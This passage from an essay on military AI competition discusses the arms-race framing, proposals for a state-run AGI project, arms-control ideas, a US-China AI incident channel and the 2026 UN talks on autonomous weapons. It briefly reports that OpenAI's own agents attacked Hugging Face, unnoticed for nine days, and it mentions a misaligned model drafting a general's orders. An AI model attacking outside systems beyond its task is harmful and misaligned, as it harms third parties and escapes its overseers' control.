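Paul Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he notes that scholars use the term for rivals who build up their forces in response to each other at well above the normal rate. Military spending on AI did not fit that definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research in 2020 at about $5 billion, less than 1% of its budget. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity or the computer than a missile, and armies would adopt it even if their enemies did not.

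The spending figure is old, and plans such as Meink's look more like a traditional build-up. Scharre's warning holds up better. He thought that belief in a race could lead states to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, whether or not the race was real. The January strategy comes close to requiring this. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the strategy assumes there is an arms race without arguing for it. She adds that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, so the measurements come from firms that profit from the contest.

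Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and asks whether deregulation helps them win. He disputes three of its supposed benefits. He doubts it can secure a lasting lead, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. To the claim that it speeds up innovation, he replies that clear rules can encourage investment. He also thinks it undermines security by spreading tools for propaganda and biological weapons and by hurrying states into building AI they cannot control.

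His first argument is strongest for ordinary military competition, in which a country gains little by skipping safety work if its rival catches up within a year. It is less convincing if, as Hendrycks and his co-authors think, a recursion could make a lead of a few months permanent. His second argument relies heavily on studies of environmental regulation, and AI companies may respond differently.

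The model partly supports a more careful argument for racing. When everyone's capability is known, a leader with a bigger lead can do more safety work and still stay ahead. A country seven months ahead could use two months for extra tests and still be five months ahead, while a country three months ahead would keep a lead of only one month. This justifies racing now only if the leader later uses its lead for safety. The January 2026 strategy covers extending the American lead but not using it for safety.

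### One project run by the state

If competition between AI developers is the problem, a government could merge them. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the US government to take charge of such a project by 2027 or 2028. Supporters imagine a single organisation with guarded buildings and vetted staff, under the defence department or a new agency. It would have no American competitor, so it could spend more time on safety.

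Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, but the benefit in their model depends on how the merger affects enmity. Suppose five companies with enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with enmity of 1. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50% if no group knows any group's capability, including its own, but stays at 67% if every group knows them all. American companies dislike losing to each other but probably don't regard it as a catastrophe, whereas two governments might. A merger across borders would work better in the model because it reduces both the number of groups and the enmity between them. The United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear work in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running.

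The security case for a state project is better. A stolen model would wipe out its owner's lead, and few companies can protect themselves against a major power's spies. But a single project puts everything worth stealing in one place. The Manhattan Project had armed guards, censored mail and a remote site at Los Alamos, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

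Secrecy would also keep out people who might notice a fault. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack in 2026 because OpenAI let outsiders see its agents' records. A classified project could employ its own critics, but they would need its permission to warn anyone outside it. Scott Sagan's history of American nuclear weapons shows how easily officers hide a near miss. A state project would also give a few officials sole access to the most capable AI, which Forethought lists among the risk factors for a coup.

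A government that took over its AI companies and put soldiers around their data centres would look to its rivals as if it was preparing to win outright. China might respond with a similar project, or with the sabotage that the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction predicts.

The Manhattan Project also shows that scientists may keep working on a weapon after their reason for starting has gone. Many joined because they feared a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience before the bomb was ready.

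A state-run project need not be run by the armed forces. In 1946, Congress took nuclear weapons development away from the Army and gave it to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. That would be the better precedent, because it separates the people who judge whether a system is safe from those who want to use it. Current policy favors neither a state-run project nor this separation. The Pentagon's strategy has a section titled "Competition > Centralized Planning", and the strategy distributes money according to how much people use each system and what it contributes to their missions.

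### Armed forces as parties to restraint

Armed forces have sometimes helped end dangerous competition. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships harassed each other at sea and occasionally collided. In 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which officers from both navies had helped negotiate. Under the agreement, captains had to keep their distance and could not aim guns or missiles at passing ships. Naval officers met every year to discuss violations, even when relations were at their worst. Both navies liked the agreement, probably because it did not limit their fleets.

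Limits on AI itself would be much harder to agree on. Fujimoto and Benz point out that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI is digital, its development is led by companies, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because researchers who study the inside of AI models cannot yet offer evidence that experts everywhere would accept. If a treaty allowed only drones that need human approval before firing, a software update could turn a thousand permitted drones into banned ones an hour after the inspectors left, without any change to the aircraft.

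Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, argue that AI falls in an arms control "dead zone". Military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to check either kind. They propose making the two easier to tell apart. Leading states and companies would form a cartel whose members marked military systems in ways that others could check, for instance with distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets.

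The idea turns a technical problem into a political one, and the Pentagon's strategy makes the political problem harder because it requires the newest commercial models for its forces. A marking scheme might still work for weapons, but it would do little about the kind of software that produced the false report on the Chinese ship.

Rules about visible behaviour would avoid some of these difficulties. Two navies could agree to keep uncrewed boats a certain distance from crewed ships, and each could use radar to check that the other complied. Fujimoto and Benz favour starting with *confidence-building measures*, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. They think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still deciding what they want AI for.

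### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important measure of this kind so far came out of the meeting between Trump and Xi. On 25 September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The two governments planned another exchange by November. Little is public about whether it took place, which officials would use the channel, or what counts as an incident.

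A channel like this would have helped the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, who needed China's help quickly and had no private way to ask for it. It requires no inspections, and neither side has to give up any capability. It also fits the race model, because a country can report an accident without revealing how advanced its AI is.

A hotline between the American and Chinese governments fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller may also have little to report. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so on the first day an honest American official could only have said that he didn't know who was responsible. Even that might be useful if it persuaded Beijing to wait. The two governments could make the hotline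 more reliable by testing it every month and agreeing what each would report. They have not yet made such arrangements for human control of nuclear launch.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The widest negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Members still managed in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The major powers accepted that ban, probably because such lasers had little military value to them, whereas autonomous weapons have a great deal.

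Members have discussed these weapons for more than a decade. At their review conference in December 2021, they failed to agree on limits and sent the matter back to a group of experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that Russia did not want to commit itself in advance and that the United States preferred a non-binding text.

The next review conference ran from 16 November to the morning of 21 November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної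 зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) says that Ukraine, which is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a new protocol. A country can want to use a weapon and also want limits on it, especially if the limits would bind its enemy too.

The members agreed only that experts should "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, and it does go further than the 2021 decision, which promised only more discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the new agreement a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling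 for negotiations.

One country can slow such talks by objecting to procedure. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members follow existing rules.

Even a strong treaty would address only part of the danger. It could make a flash war less likely and keep human soldiers in positions where they can refuse orders. It would probably not cover decision-support systems like Maven, or a misaligned model that drafts a general's orders.

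InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers want governments to consider a process outside the convention, where no single state would have a veto. Campaigners took that route with anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the 1997 treaty that banned them, but most countries joined and the use of mines fell sharply. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because Russia still had mines and they feared an invasion.
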